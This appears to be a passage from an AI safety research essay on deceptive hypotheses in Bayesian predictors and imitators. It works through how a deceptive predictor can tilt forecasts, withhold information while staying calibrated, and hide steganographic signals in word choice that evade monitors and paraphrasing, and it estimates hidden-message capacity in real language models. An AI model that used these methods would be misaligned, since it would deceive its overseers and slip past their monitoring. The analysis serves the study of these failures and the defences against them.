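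Elsewhere in the thread, Cohen described tilting as a way for a deceptive model to salvage something once it accepts that it can't get a false prediction past the safeguards. The model could shift probability from one action the demonstrator might well choose to another that suits the model slightly better. Calling this salvage is fair if there are few such choices and each matters little, but less so if there are many.

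The theorems Cohen and colleagues proved for their own imitator leave the same kind of room. One bounds the expected sum of the cubed probabilities that the imitator asks for help. They note that this permits infinitely many requests, as long as these become rarer. Their bound on the KL divergence between the histories the imitator and the demonstrator would produce grows as t^(2/3) after t steps, so the average per step goes to zero while the bound on the total keeps rising.

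No better proof could completely remove the gap between deterministic and random behaviour. Foster and colleagues study how far a learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's after n demonstrations. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For an expert who chooses partly at random, their upper bound on the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many demonstrations reduce the bound by a factor of 10 rather than 100. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general. Even with only two candidate policies and a learner that can consult the expert during learning, the shortfall in some cases is of order 1/√n with a probability of at least one in eight.

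This result is about honest errors by a learner with limited data. It matters for deception because the two candidate policies are too similar for the data to distinguish reliably, and a deceptive policy could be just as similar to an honest one.

The size of the slow term depends on the variance in expected reward caused by the expert's random choices. Choosing at random between synonyms adds nothing to this variance, because the reward is the same either way. Flat forecasts therefore matter in this analysis only where the plausible options differ in expected reward.

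### Probability or log-odds

The measure of influence used so far, the amount of probability moved, suits a system that samples its choices from the forecast. Many people instead compare the forecast risk with a threshold. Suppose the operators of a dam will lower the water level if the risk of failure this month exceeds 1 in 50,000. The honest forecast is 1 in 10,000, so they should act. A deceptive hypothesis that gives 1 in 100,000 changes the probability by only 0.00009 but reverses the decision.

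This lie increases the expected loss by about 0.00014 nats. If the dam fails, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the deceptive hypothesis loses an extra ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Otherwise, its loss is about 0.00009 nats lower, because it gave a slightly higher probability to the dam holding. In general, dividing a small risk r by a factor k increases the expected loss by about r × (ln k − 1 + 1/k), so the penalty is smaller for rarer events.

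A natural measure for such cases is the change in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Lowering the predicted risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 changes the log-odds by 2.3. The same change starting from even odds, to 10 to 1 against, adds 0.55 nats of loss, about 4,000 times as much as understating the rare risk. The loss budget allows only 12 such changes from even odds, but about 49,000 tenfold understatements of a 1-in-10,000 risk. A given change in log-odds therefore adds less loss where the model is confident, at least for rare events.

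The right measure depends on the harm. Cohen and colleagues argue that a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% should concern people much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%, since people may have very good reasons for keeping the second event so unlikely. Both are increases of about one percentage point, but in log-odds the first is an increase of 0.7 and the second an increase of 16. Falsely stating the higher figure incurs a log loss of 0.003 nats in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so the penalty hardly reflects the difference in concern. Bengio and colleagues also use log-odds, defining a dangerous predictor by how much its deployment raises the log-odds of harm.

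A mixture offers some protection against understated risks. If the honest hypothesis has half the weight and forecasts the dam's failure at 1 in 10,000, the mixture's forecast is at least 1 in 20,000, and the operators will still act. The deceptive hypothesis needs at least 90% of the weight to make the mixture understate a risk tenfold.

There is no matching limit on how far the mixture can overstate a risk. *Convergence and Loss Bounds* gives an example in which the true probability that symbol t is a one is 1/(2t³), while under a rival hypothesis it is 1/(2t²). Ones quickly become so rare under both hypotheses that a long run of zeros is little evidence for one over the other. If the two start at even odds and the first thousand symbols are zeros, the mixture overstates the probability of a one by a factor of about 440, and the factor keeps growing. The difference between the mixture's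 probability and the true one still tends to zero, as the convergence theorem requires.

### Thousands of minor choices, or a single decisive one

Suppose a company asks a system 10,000 times a year to choose between two equally good couriers, and a dispatcher records their own choice each time. A deceptive hypothesis that favours the first courier can use its 6.9 nats to tilt every choice by just under two percentage points. The first courier then gets about 186 more orders, or 1.9% of the total.

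The number of orders varies by chance with a standard deviation of 50, so the deceptive hypothesis has moved the total by 3.7 standard deviations. The shift in standard deviations is √(2B), regardless of the number of choices. At a million choices, the 6.9 nats yield 1,857 extra orders, which is still 3.7 standard deviations but only 0.19% of the choices.

The gain grows without limit if each altered choice has a fixed value, such as the profit on one delivery, but a gain measured as the courier's share of the business shrinks toward zero as orders accumulate. A small change in share can still decide a close contest. Suppose the courier with more orders at the end of the year wins an exclusive contract. Raising the first courier's chance of winning from 50% to 90% takes an expected loss of about 0.82 nats, whether there are ten thousand orders or ten million. An expected loss of the full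 6.9 nats raises the chance to about 99.99%.

Suppose instead that the company awards the contract in one decision, and that the honest forecast gives each courier a 50% chance of being the expert's choice. The deceptive hypothesis can raise the first courier's chance to 90% by taking an extra expected loss of 0.51 nats. If the honest forecast were certain that the expert would choose the second courier, giving the first a 90% chance would add 2.3 nats. Either loss fits within the budget, so the deceptive hypothesis can tilt one decisive choice even where the honest forecast is confident.

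Shifting the even forecast raises expected loss less here partly because less probability has to move. For shifts of the same size, the advantage of hedged predictions disappears when the shift is large. Moving 0.4 of the probability raises expected loss by 0.51 nats whether the forecast starts at 50/50 or at certainty, and larger shifts raise it more from 50/50.

The two cases also leave different evidence. Against the certain forecast, the deceptive hypothesis is sure to lose 2.3 nats when the expert's own choice arrives, so its odds fall tenfold. At the even choice, the expert picks the first courier half the time, which raises the deceptive hypothesis's odds by a factor of 1.8. The other half of the time, its odds fall by a factor of five. After one such decision, nobody could tell from the record whether the forecast was a lie or a well-informed guess.

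We can use Foster and colleagues' variance to compare many small choices with one large one when the total stakes are equal. The variance is 2,500 for 10,000 even choices worth 1 unit each, and 25 million for a single even choice worth 10,000 units. Their guarantee depends on the square root of the variance, so its slow term is 100 times as large for the single choice.

The ratio is the same if total added loss is limited to 0.02 nats. Within that limit, a deceptive hypothesis can tilt the probabilities in each of the 10,000 small choices by 0.001, for an expected gain of 10 units. Alternatively, it can raise the chance of its preferred outcome in the single choice from 50% to 60%, for an expected gain of 1,000 units.

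## When the honest predictor hedges because the problem is too hard

Shifting a prediction away from the honest forecast without knowing the outcome always raises expected loss if outcomes follow that forecast, as they do when the honest hypothesis gives 50% to a fair coin. But sometimes the outcome is already fixed, and the honest hypothesis hedges only because it can't do the calculation. A deceptive hypothesis that can do it can work out each outcome in advance, so it can gain weight by departing from the honest forecast.

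### Why an even forecast can be the best available

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives the example of a friend who sees a car with the number plate 7614829 and bets at generous odds that the number is not prime. Mental arithmetic shows that the number is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5. Given that and how common primes of that size are, the probability that it is prime is about 22%. The number is not prime, since it equals 271 × 28099. The 22% reflects only a shortage of computation, like the even forecast for the torn till receipt.

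Cryptography provides the extreme case. A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string of bits that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator has this property exactly when no efficient predictor that sees the earlier bits can guess the next one noticeably better than chance.

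Kosoy proves a similar result for a *hard-core bit*, which is a yes-or-no fact about a function's input. The bit is easy to compute from the input, but no efficient algorithm can guess it from the output noticeably better than chance. For an efficient predictor that sees only the output, a constant forecast of 1/2 is optimal, up to a negligible margin. Kosoy measures forecasts by squared error, so this forecast scores 0.25. If an efficient program averaged 0.24, answering "yes" with its forecast probability would guess the bit correctly at least 51% of the time, which contradicts the assumption that the bit is hard to guess.

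The result extends to patterns in which "yes" and "no" are not equally common. Researchers call a pattern *irreducible* with expectation α if no efficient procedure can pick out a sizeable group of cases in which the answer is "yes" noticeably more or less often than α. Kosoy's theorems imply that always forecasting α is then optimal for an honest predictor with limited time, and that any other optimal efficient forecast is close to α on average.

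Finzi and colleagues measure this kind of uncertainty with *time-bounded entropy*, which is roughly the expected log loss of the best model that runs within a given time limit. They prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum possible entropy for an efficient observer. Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into 1,000 bits. A predictor with unlimited time could try every seed, so its expected loss over the whole string is at most 256 bits, or 177 nats. By the theorem, an efficient predictor's expected loss is at least 998 bits, or 692 nats, less a negligible correction. So the honest efficient predictor loses over 500 nats that a hypothesis with enough computing power could avoid.

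Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They depend on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) reports that the problem was still open in late November 2026, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back major cryptographic results. A secret method for breaking a cipher would give its owner the kind of advantage at issue here, because they could predict bits that look random to everyone else.

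Much weaker forms of hardness would also make the honest predictor hedge. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a cellular automaton, a row of 64 cells, each on or off, that a fixed rule updates at every step. The models made no progress in predicting the result after 48 steps of a rule known as rule 30, although an ordinary program can compute it exactly with only 3,072 cell updates. In a separate test with eight steps, a model learned to predict the result about as well as possible. The 48-step forecast is hedged because of limits on what the network can compute, and a hypothesis that contained the short program would predict the result with certainty.

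Text can also be hard to predict even when its author found it easy to write. Finzi and colleagues give the example of two prime numbers and their product. Someone who picks two large primes can multiply them in moments, but if the product comes first on the page, a reader has to factor it to predict the primes.

### A thousand bits that look like coin flips

Suppose a predictor must forecast 1,000 bits, half of them ones, and the honest hypothesis can't do better than 50% on any of them. A deceptive hypothesis can compute every bit in advance and aims to skew the forecasts towards "1". The table compares several strategies with the honest one.

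| Strategy | Probability of "1" when the bit is 1 | Probability of "1" when the bit is 0 | Total gain over the honest hypothesis (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay hedged | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Tilt blindly | 70% | 70% | −87 |
| Reveal only the ones | 90% | 50% | +294 |
| Reveal everything, at 90% confidence | 90% | 10% | +588 |
| Reveal everything, with certainty | 100% | 0% | +693 |

The blind tilt and the selective hypothesis, which reveals only the ones, have the same average forecast, 70%. Relative to the honest forecast, the blind tilt gains 0.34 nats on each one and loses 0.51 on each zero. The selective hypothesis gains ln 1.8, or 0.59 nats, on each one and loses nothing on the zeros, where its forecast equals the honest one.

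Starting from even odds, the selective hypothesis is favoured by more than 1,000 to 1 after twelve ones, which take about 24 bits to appear. After all 1,000 bits, it leads by 294 nats. That lead also leaves room for later deception, because it raises the loss budget from the usual 6.9 nats to 301. The larger budget allows 65 lies that each assign 1% to an outcome with a 99% probability, instead of only one.

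The deceptive hypothesis can use its lead immediately. If it gives 90% to "1" on the ones, it can give up to 72% to "1" on every bit it identifies as a zero and still match the honest hypothesis's total loss.

A calibration check would quickly expose the strategy of revealing only the ones. Forecasts are *calibrated* if outcomes happen about as often as forecast, so outcomes forecast at 50% happen about half the time. Under this strategy, the bit is always zero after a forecast of 50% and always one after a forecast of 90%. Anyone who noticed this could read the hidden answers from the forecasts.

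A more careful deceptive hypothesis can withhold information and stay calibrated. Suppose each bit records whether one of 1,000 sealed devices has a fault that only a long calculation can reveal. Two rival factories made 500 devices each, and half of each batch is faulty. The deceptive hypothesis gives the correct answer with certainty for every device from the second factory and 50% for every device from the first. This favours the first factory, because buyers learn about all the faults in its rival's devices and none of the faults in its own. The forecasts are all calibrated, and their total log loss is 347 nats lower than that of the honest hypothesis, which gives 50% for every device.

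*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) works out how far an informed expert can depart from truthful forecasts and still pass a calibration test. In the model, a decision-maker trusts the expert's forecasts as long as they pass the test, and the expert faces a heavy penalty for failing. For a broad class of random processes, the expert can blend truthful forecasts in any proportions, provided that each announced probability equals the average of the truthful ones behind it. The expert can therefore make the forecasts less informative than truthful ones, but can't bias them on average.

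One example is a place where each day has an 80% chance of the same weather as the day before. A truthful forecaster announces an 80% or 20% chance of rain, and a vaguer one announces 60% or 40%. Both can pass the test. Under log loss, the vaguer forecaster beats someone who always says 50% by 0.02 nats a day, while the truthful one beats them by 0.19. If the mixture contains no truthful forecaster, the vaguer one gains weight while withholding most of what it knows.

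### Why the penalty turns into a gain

The deviation argument compares the deceptive hypothesis with an honest hypothesis. If outcomes follow a true distribution P, the honest forecast is h and the deceptive forecast is q, then

average gain of q over h = KL(P‖h) − KL(P‖q).

If the honest forecast equals the true distribution, the first term is zero and the deceptive hypothesis can at best tie. But when the outcome is certain and the honest forecast is 50%, the first term is 0.69 nats, and any forecast closer to the truth gains weight. Premise 3 of the deviation argument, that each deviation increases log loss relative to the honest hypothesis, is then false. Premise 1 soon fails too, because the honest hypothesis loses its share of the mixture.

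Realizability fails here because no hypothesis in the mixture is the true source, not even the honest one, which is the best that limited computation allows. The mixture still has a different guarantee, which is that on any sequence its total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most ln(1/prior weight of that hypothesis). If the selective hypothesis starts with half the weight, the mixture's total loss over the 1,000 bits is at most 0.69 nats more than that hypothesis's. The mixture therefore predicts far better than the honest hypothesis alone, because it follows the deceptive one.

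*On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (Duchi, Marsden and Valiant, 2021) studies guarantees of this kind for families of models with d adjustable parameters. Over n forecasts, a suitable mixture of the models has a total loss that exceeds the best single model's by order d log n, even if the true source is outside the family. A learner that must forecast with one member of the family at a time has an excess loss that, in the worst cases, grows at least as fast as √(γn), where γ is the total variation distance between the truth and the family.

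These results favour mixtures, but they limit how much worse a learner can predict than the best model in its family, rather than the truth. If that model is deceptive, a tighter limit keeps the learner closer to it.

### Giving honest hypotheses the same computing power

The obvious remedy is to include an honest hypothesis that can do the same calculations and predicts every bit with certainty. The hypothesis that reveals only the ones is then 399 nats behind after 1,000 bits. It falls 0.69 nats further behind each time it answers 50% for a bit it has calculated to be zero, so ten such answers use up the usual budget.

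A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a way to treat all hypotheses equally, using a mixture of every program up to some fixed length and running time. The mixture's prediction errors exceed those of any predictor within these limits by no more than that predictor's description length in bits. A program that computes an answer and then sometimes hides it should have an honest counterpart that skips the hiding and takes no longer to run. If the honest counterpart needs 100 more bits of code, it starts 69 nats behind, and after about 174 of the 1,000 bits it overtakes the program that reveals only the 1s.

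If no program within the time limit can predict the bits, a deceptive hypothesis can't predict them either, so unbreakable ciphers are not the main worry. The danger is greatest for problems that are too hard for the honest hypotheses in the mixture but not for a deceptive one. Such a gap could arise if the designers wrote the honest hypotheses by hand and found the others by an open-ended search, or if training found a deceptive predictor before an equally capable honest one.

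Even with equal computing power, a deceptive hypothesis can avoid a loss penalty by choosing which problems to work on. Suppose the time limit allows each hypothesis to check 100 of the 1,000 devices. An honest hypothesis checks 50 from each factory, while a deceptive one checks 100 from the second factory. Each reports everything it finds and gives 50% for the rest, so both score 69 nats better than a hypothesis that checks nothing. The deceptive one loses no weight to the honest one, even though it reveals faults only in the second factory's devices. Log loss penalises a hypothesis for withholding an answer that an honest rival has found, but not for neglecting a question that the rival did not have time to answer either.

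A second reply is to assume that deceptive hypotheses are rare, as Kosoy's scheme for querying a human does. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one commenter considers also assuming that every other hypothesis is safe to follow at any given time. The commenter calls this "cheating", because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis, and would prefer to assume that any dangerous strategy takes a long program to describe, even given a model of the human demonstrator.

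A low prior weight on the deceptive hypothesis can't protect the predictor for long if that hypothesis has better information. A lead of 294 nats multiplies its odds by about 10¹²⁷, so it would overtake the honest hypothesis within 1,000 bits even if its prior weight were 10¹²⁷ times smaller. More hard bits would overcome an even lower prior weight. The assumption has to concern the ratio of the deceptive hypothesis's prior weight to that of an honest hypothesis that predicts equally well.

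### The dispute over competing with better-informed hypotheses

In the same discussion, Christiano and Kosoy disagreed about how a predictor could contain such an honest rival. Kosoy hoped to write down a good enough prior in advance. Christiano found this frightening, because an attacker might exploit any gap the designers left in it. He preferred a predictor that is "epistemically competitive with an attacker" inside one of its own hypotheses. If the attacker finds an improvement on the predictor's prior, the predictor should find it too.

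In Christiano's example of choosing what to compute, simulated beings inside a hypothesis might realise that a certain class of decisions matters more than others, and simulate only those situations. A competitive predictor would also detect this, and would give more weight to being in one of them. For the factories, this suggests an honest hypothesis that identifies which devices matter as well as the deceptive one does, and checks those first. Christiano thought that a predictor without this ability would have problems for other reasons anyway.

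Kosoy answered that attackers can't exploit every gap, because a biased prior mostly favours simulated universes that fit the bias, and beings who evolved there would tend to share it. They would then aim at the wrong targets and predict our world less well than the true hypothesis. Christiano was not persuaded. He expected the simplest good predictor that fits on a real computer to work out which aspects of reality matter for its predictions and consider only those, though he didn't believe reality works that way. He also expected attackers to benefit from logical facts they had learned as they evolved, which the designers' prior didn't account for.

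Kosoy replied that the search should instead arrive at an *infra-Bayesian* hypothesis, which models only the parts of reality that the available computing resources allow. In infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Kosoy helped develop, a hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions, so it can leave some questions open. For the sealed devices, such a hypothesis could state that half of each batch is faulty without giving a probability for any particular device. It would be true even though it can't do the long calculation, so the hypotheses would again include the true description of the data, in a weaker sense.

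This would stop the evidence from counting against the honest hypothesis just because that hypothesis can't do the calculation. It would not by itself stop a deceptive hypothesis from answering the questions the honest one leaves open. The predictor would still need a rule for when to rely on a hypothesis that makes more specific claims, and a record of correct answers about the second factory's devices would make the deceptive one look reliable. Kosoy said that some details of the framework still needed work, and that fully specifying the right prior would be most of the way to artificial general intelligence.

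Christiano also asked whether anyone knew how to write an algorithm that finds all the relevant hypotheses. An attacker's task is easier because it only has to think about a short list. Kosoy suggested several approaches, such as training many networks from different random starting points, or training a second model to make the opposite prediction and comparing how easily each is learned. Kosoy said none of them was close to a solution.

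Elsewhere in the discussion, Kosoy gave a more general reason for optimism, under the name "strategy stealing". The argument is that a malign predictor that deliberately makes a false forecast must have some method for working out the truth. If training is powerful enough to find that predictor, it should also be powerful enough to find an honest one that uses the same method but declines to answer when plausible hypotheses disagree.

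Another participant objected that training might find the malign predictor much more easily than the honest one. In their toy model, two predictors plan equally well and differ only in their goals. A deceptive predictor performs well in training whatever its goal, so the goal can be very simple, whereas an honest predictor must contain a full description of what its designers want. Kosoy replied that the goal needed here, accurate prediction with the option to abstain, is not complicated.

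Kosoy suggested that a kind of transitivity might be enough to answer Christiano's question about finding every relevant hypothesis. If the learner finds a hypothesis that has found a second one, the learner should find the second one too. Kosoy thought this was plausible but did not know how to prove it.

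## Hidden signals in the choice among plausible continuations

A deceptive policy can exploit a hedged forecast without making any outcome more likely overall. If four next words are equally plausible, it can use a secret to choose which one to write. Someone who knows how to interpret the choice learns something about the secret, but the words look like fair draws from the honest forecast to everyone else. Whether the signal is penalized depends on what the person checking can see and whether the policy chooses the word.

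### Perfect security and the entropy limit

*Steganography* hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin start from a standard puzzle in which two prisoners may write to each other as long as the warden, who reads every letter, finds no hidden message. They use a definition of *perfect security* that they credit to the cryptographer Christian Cachin, which requires the KL divergence between the distributions of ordinary and message-carrying letters to be zero. The two distributions are therefore identical, so they have the same average surprise, and no statistical test can separate them, however much computing power the warden has.

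Cachin also proposed a weaker standard for long sequences, which requires only that the divergence per symbol tend to zero. Wang and Moulin object that the total can still grow without limit, and the warden's error rate then tends to zero. For example, if the total after N words is 0.07√N nats, then after 10,000 words the average is 0.0007 nats per word but the total is 7 nats, which typically means odds of about 1,000 to 1 against an innocent explanation.

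Under perfect security, a hidden message can contain at most as much information as the entropy of the distribution over words. The recipient has to recover the message from the words, so the words must have at least as much entropy as the message, and perfect security fixes the entropy of the words. Wang and Moulin prove that, over a long run of independent symbols, a sender who is free to choose every symbol can reach this limit if the warden only reads the text and doesn't alter it.

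Message sizes are easiest to give in bits, where one bit is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An even four-way choice carries two bits and a fair coin flip carries one. A choice between options at 90% and 10% carries 0.47 bits, one between options at 99% and 1% carries 0.08, and an outcome that is certain carries none. A ten-bit message, enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities, takes five even four-way choices or about 124 choices between options at 99% and 1%. Wang and Moulin also cover senders who can only make small edits to an existing text. If the text is a string of fair coin flips and the sender may change at most 11% of them, the limit on the message's size falls from one bit per flip to half a bit.

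The entropy limit includes every difference between words, even those that don't matter to anyone. A choice between two equally likely synonyms can carry as much of a message as a choice between any other two equally likely words.

### What different observers can measure

Perfect security gives a divergence of zero for an observer who sees only the words. Other observers measure something else. Let q_s be the policy's distribution over words when its secret is s, and suppose that averaging q_s over all possible secrets gives exactly the honest forecast p. Someone who compares q_s with p measures KL(q_s‖p), which is the average of ln q_s(x) − ln p(x) over the words the policy writes. Averaged over secrets as well, the two terms become entropies:

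average of KL(q_s‖p) = entropy of p − average entropy of q_s.

The right-hand side is the *mutual information* between the secret and the word. It measures how much knowing either one reduces uncertainty about the other, and the amount is the same in both directions.

In the four-word example, the entropy is ln 4 without the secret and zero with it. The average divergence is therefore 1.39 nats, or exactly two bits, which is the full size of the message. A scorer who reads the policy's actual probabilities can measure all of this divergence without knowing the secret, because the policy gives 100% to a word that the honest forecast puts at 25%.

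A forecaster whose stated probabilities depend on a secret also pays when someone scores them on outside data. The outcomes follow p and have nothing to do with the secret, so the expected extra loss is the average of KL(p‖q_s), with the distributions in the opposite order. Palomar and Verdú (2008), in *Lautum Information*, study this reversed quantity and name it by spelling "mutual" backwards. The table gives the average penalty in nats per word when all secrets are equally likely:

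| Effect of the secret | Observer who sees only the words | Scorer who reads the probabilities | Forecaster scored on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves one percentage point between two even options | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Gives one of 16 words 1/2 and the others 1/30 each | 0 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Settles which of four words appears | 0 | 1.39 | infinite |

If the policy's choices do not average out to p, a scorer who reads the probabilities measures the information in the message plus a remainder visible in the outputs. The lecture notes *Variational Characterizations* give this as the "golden formula", in which the average divergence from any reference distribution equals the mutual information plus the divergence of the averaged output from that reference. Suppose the secret is a coin flip that picks between two of the four words, and the policy never writes the other two. The average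 divergence is still 1.39 nats. Half of it is the one-bit message, and the other half comes from avoiding two good words, which anyone can notice.

Because the remainder is never negative, the total distribution penalty limits how much information the message can carry. A policy with a total penalty of 6.9 nats can reveal at most ten bits about its secret on average, however many words it writes. Spreading smaller tilts over more choices allows more steering for the same loss, but it doesn't raise this limit.

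The exchange rate is less exact for a forecaster scored on outside data. With small tilts between two even options, 6.9 nats of loss again allow about ten bits to pass to someone who sees words drawn from the forecast. With the 16-word deviation in the table, the same loss covers 15 words and about 16 bits. (A published probability is an output too, and log loss barely limits what its exact digits can carry, so designers who publish forecasts have a reason to round them.)

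Any fact that the policy knows and the observer doesn't can serve as the secret, even if no accomplice shares it, and the policy can use it to influence outcomes as well as to send messages. Suppose the company with two equally good couriers lets a policy assign its 10,000 orders directly. Each order has an even chance of being worth 10 units or 1 unit to whoever delivers it, and only the policy can tell which. If the policy gives every valuable order to the first courier and every other order to the second, each courier still gets about half the orders, but the first earns about 50,000 units, compared with 27,500 under a fair draw.

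To an observer who sees only the assignments, they look like fair coin flips. An observer who also knows what each order was worth gains 0.69 nats of evidence per order, so ten orders give odds of about 1,000 to 1 against the honest policy. Knowing what was at stake in each choice can therefore help a monitor more than a longer record of the choices.

### Who makes the random draw

In these examples the policy chooses which word appears, but many predictors cannot. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) defines a language model as a deterministic algorithm that turns the text so far into a probability distribution. A separate step then draws the next word at random from that distribution.

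In a Bayesian mixture built this way, a hypothesis can only assign probabilities. If it gives the honest forecast whatever its secret is, and the draw is independent of the secret, the word drawn carries no information about the secret. Sending a signal requires changing the assigned probabilities, which brings the usual penalties for deviating from the honest forecast.

The signal is also weaker when the deceptive hypothesis has only part of the posterior weight. Suppose it has half the weight and gives 100% to one of the four equally plausible words, while the honest hypothesis gives 25% to each. The mixture then gives that word 62.5%, and the drawn word carries 0.45 bits of information about the secret instead of two. If an outside outcome arrives at that step, it has a three-in-four chance of being one of the other words, which would eliminate the deceptive hypothesis.

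Some systems always output the most probable word instead of drawing one at random, which can give a hypothesis more control. If two words are exactly tied under the honest forecast, a tilt of 0.01 percentage points decides which one appears. That tilt adds about 0.00000002 nats of expected loss, so a loss budget of 6.9 nats covers some 345 million such choices. Exact ties are rare in practice, but a near tie takes only a slightly larger tilt. When the word is drawn at random, a tilt of 0.01 percentage points changes it only once in 10,000 times.

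A policy can also select among units larger than single words, such as whole drafts. Suppose an agent writes four drafts of a document and submits one. Even if every word in every draft came from a fair draw, the choice of draft can depend on a secret. Picking one of four drafts makes any text at most four times as likely as it was, so the choice can convey at most two bits per document. But a scorer who checks only the word-by-word probabilities of the submitted draft will measure no penalty. Measuring the actual penalty requires information about the selection, such as the discarded drafts.

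### Watermarks as a benign use

A developer who controls the random draw can use the same freedom to leave a hidden mark in a model's output, and anyone with the secret key can later confirm where the text came from. Christ and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, any language model's output can be marked so that no efficient test can distinguish it from unmarked text without the key, even if the tester can send the model any prompts. This is weaker than perfect security, because a tester with unlimited computing power might succeed.

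Allowing unlimited prompts makes the guarantee much harder to meet. Christ and colleagues describe a rival scheme, by Kuditipudi and colleagues, in which each response looks ordinary by itself but several responses together show correlations. For example, suppose one secret value determines two choices, each among four equally likely words. Each word looks random on its own, but only four of the 16 possible pairs ever occur, and an observer can notice this without learning the secret.

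The entropy limit also applies to watermarks. If a model always answers a prompt in the same way, any mark would visibly change the answer. Christ and colleagues show that every undetectable scheme must leave outputs with very little randomness unmarked, because such outputs appear so often that people could notice a change in their frequency.

Text can carry a hidden signal even when the choice of each word involves little randomness. Earlier watermarks that survived heavy editing needed entropy per *token* (a word or word fragment) that grew with the size of the vocabulary. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) describes a watermark that needs only one bit of entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough stretch of text. The watermark is undetectable without the key and survives random replacement of almost half the tokens, given an unproven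 but established assumption that a certain decoding problem is hard.

That result weakens a natural defence against hidden messages, having a trusted system swap words for synonyms. Mazor and colleagues count such paraphrasing as random replacement, so a monitor can't assume that it will erase a signal. Deliberate editing can do more. If every token is an even choice between two words, an editor who may change any half of the tokens can reach half of all possible texts, so no mark can reliably survive.

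### How much capacity real models have

The entropy of a model's outputs sets an upper limit on how much hidden information it could send under perfect security. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this entropy for several open-weight language models and reported it as a *branching factor*, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average uncertainty. A branching factor of 2 corresponds to one bit per token, and a factor of 4 to two bits.

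| Setting | Branching factor | Approximate capacity per token |
|---|---|---|
| Start of an output, base model | up to 12 | 3.6 bits |
| Start of an output, after alignment training | as low as 1.2 | 0.3 bits |
| Stories, base model | 4.05 | 2.0 bits |
| Stories, after training on example answers | 2.35 | 1.2 bits |
| Stories, after further training on preferences | 2.17 | 1.1 bits |
| Science and mathematics questions, six models | 1.23 to 1.35 | 0.3 to 0.4 bits |

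The measurements exclude the least likely tokens, as the models' sampling settings did, and the science questions used a setting that favours likely tokens even more. Sampling from the full distribution would leave somewhat more capacity for hidden signals. Most of the models are from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, released in 2023 and 2024, and newer systems may differ.

Alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and safe, thus reduces the capacity for hidden signals as a side effect. In the story-writing case it nearly halves the number of bits per token, and most of the reduction comes from training on example answers. But Yang and colleagues found that unexpected context, such as news that part of a plan has failed, makes the next tokens less predictable again, though the effect is smaller in heavily aligned models.

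Even a low rate adds up over a long text. At 1.1 bits per token, a 500-token story has room for about 560 bits, enough for 70 characters at eight bits each. Models trained to reason at length had the lowest branching factor on the science questions, 1.23, but they also write much more. At that branching factor, 10,000 tokens of reasoning could carry about 3,000 bits.

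## Reward-seeking policies tied to an uncertain model

The distribution penalty measures a policy against a trusted forecast. Developers who want a system to act like a careful person do not know the true probabilities of that person's actions. Their model is trained on a record of the person's behaviour, and it hedges partly because it is uncertain what the person would do next. A reward-seeking agent can exploit this uncertainty.

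Cohen and colleagues analyse this problem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. In their set-up, trusted humans choose the first actions in a long sequence, and a Bayesian mixture learns to predict them. A reinforcement-learning agent then takes over and seeks the highest reward under a cap on its KL divergence from the mixture. The cap applies to the agent's whole lifetime, and the agent's policy is the first argument of the divergence, as in the distribution penalty. The mixture serves as the *base model*, like the frozen starting model in chatbot training.

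The cap is meant to keep the agent away from the maximum reward. A reward signal only approximates what its designers want, and the surest way to maximize it may be to seize control of it. The paper therefore treats near-maximal reward as a sign of danger.

### What a good imitation leaves open

Training an imitator on human actions makes the divergence from the humans to the imitator small, but safety depends on the divergence from the agent to the humans, which can still be infinite. Suppose the humans would never press a certain button, and the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 1%. The imitator's expected extra loss is only 0.01 nats per step. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time matches the imitator exactly and incurs no penalty, even though its divergence from the humans is infinite.

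The imitator's 1% may be reasonable. If the record contains no situation like this one, hypotheses that disagree about the button have predicted the record equally well, so the data don't favour the right one. A forecast of zero would be unjustified, and its loss would be infinite if a human did press the button.

Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a cap on total variation distance, the agent raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its reward, even if the base model imitates humans perfectly. With a cap of one percentage point, the agent can move that much probability to an action the humans would never take. A finite KL penalty at least rules out any action to which the base model gives zero probability.

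### A switching twin for every hypothesis

The paper's main result, Theorem 1, uses Solomonoff's prior, in which each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's prior weight. The theorem concerns an event E that has not yet happened, such as the agent's next action being likely to send an email to the White House.

Every hypothesis in the mixture has a twin that makes identical predictions until E happens. After E, the twin predicts that the actions will follow a near-optimal policy for the agent's reward. Its program is longer than the original because it also needs a test for E, a definition of the reward, a threshold for when a policy is good enough, and fixed code for searching through policies. The program doesn't have to contain the policy itself, because it finds the policy by search.

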